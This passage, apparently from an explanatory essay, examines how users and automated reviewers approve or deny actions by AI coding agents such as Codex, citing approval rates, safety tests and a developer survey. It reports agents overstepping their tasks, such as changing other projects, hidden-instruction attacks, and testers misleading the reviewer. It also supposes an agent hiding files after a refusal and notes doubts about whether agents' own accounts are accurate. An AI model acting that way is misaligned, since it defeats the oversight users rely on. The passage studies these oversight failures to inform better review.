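- After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests. The ratios vary with the task and sandbox settings. Across OpenAI's internal use, Auto-review approved about 99% of requests, and Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

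These figures measure convenience, not how many harmful actions got through, and the same is true of the approval rate among Claude Code's users. In OpenAI's separate safety tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent went too far on its own and 99.3% of a set of attacks using hidden instructions, though testers also found ways to mislead it.

The recovery rate suggests that a reason can help an agent. If Codex is told that a deletion is too broad, it can delete fewer files. But OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with denials that give no reason, so the agent might have recovered nearly as often without one. The result is even weaker evidence of how a person would use the same reason, because the person usually never sees it. In the illustration, the user hears about 3 of the 7 denied actions, and only when Codex asks what to do.

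Those three requests are probably harder and riskier than the average of the 720. With so few interruptions, the user has more time for each one and less reason to click through out of habit. But the user has also seen less of the work and may know little about it, so fewer interruptions may not improve decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the requests that a model had escalated approved just as much overreach as people who saw every request.

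Imai, Shin and colleagues criticize risk scores in courts for predicting what a defendant will do if released but not whether bail would prevent it. The same criticism applies to risk scores for an AI agent's actions. A 7% chance that a deletion destroys wanted files is the risk of approving it, but the benefit of refusing depends on what the agent does next. Refusing prevents little if the agent then moves the files somewhere nobody can find them, and a lot if it makes a backup before deleting them. An overseer would benefit from knowing which response is more likely, but neither a score nor a cited rule contains that information.

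Some of OpenAI's staff read explanations, but only after the agent has acted. When security software reports that Codex has done something unusual, another AI system examines the logs, including the user's request and the approval decisions, and sends an analysis to the security team. The team then judges whether the event was expected, an innocent mistake or a reason to escalate. A written analysis is more useful here than in an approval prompt, because the reader has more time and the agent isn't waiting. OpenAI doesn't report how often the team finds the analysis wrong.

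### What software developers look for

In the interviews and survey mentioned earlier, Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they decide whether to grant an agent permission. The table gives some of the responses from the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions.

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow an action in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
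| More likely to allow access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to allow the deletion of files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never allow full control of the computer | 56.1% |

Most of these are facts about the action that a tool could state as reasons. An overseer can check "this command only reads files" or "this folder is outside the project" more easily than a probability. The answers also resemble rules, many of which the tool could cite. Whether an action fits the task is harder to judge, because it depends on what the user meant. Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the interviewees had asked, such as changing other projects in the same workspace.

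When one interviewee sees a deletion request, they ask "why do you want to delete this?" and, if the answer is good, prefer to do the deletion by hand. In practice that question goes to the agent, but 62.6% of survey respondents said they sometimes doubt whether agents are doing what they claim. A reason from a separate tool might be more convincing, but the study didn't cover that.

Developers want more information but don't always read what they have. 57.9% wanted lasting records of the agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. But 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. A tool that adds a paragraph of explanation to every prompt could make this worse. Salerno and colleagues suggest making the important parts easier to find instead of showing more. For the old drafts, that might mean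 putting "no backup exists" first and linking to the full log.

The survey doesn't compare scores, verdicts and reasons. One interviewee asked for clearer risk levels, which would be verdicts, but one request doesn't show how many others would want them or whether they would help. In the violence-risk research, the experts' favourite messages also had no proven effect on decisions.

People's reports of their own attention need particular caution. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Deadlines also affect how much people read. One developer who had three hours to deliver a piece of work described deciding to read nothing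 and only test the result at the end. The form of the report makes no difference to someone in that position unless the tool itself can stop the action.
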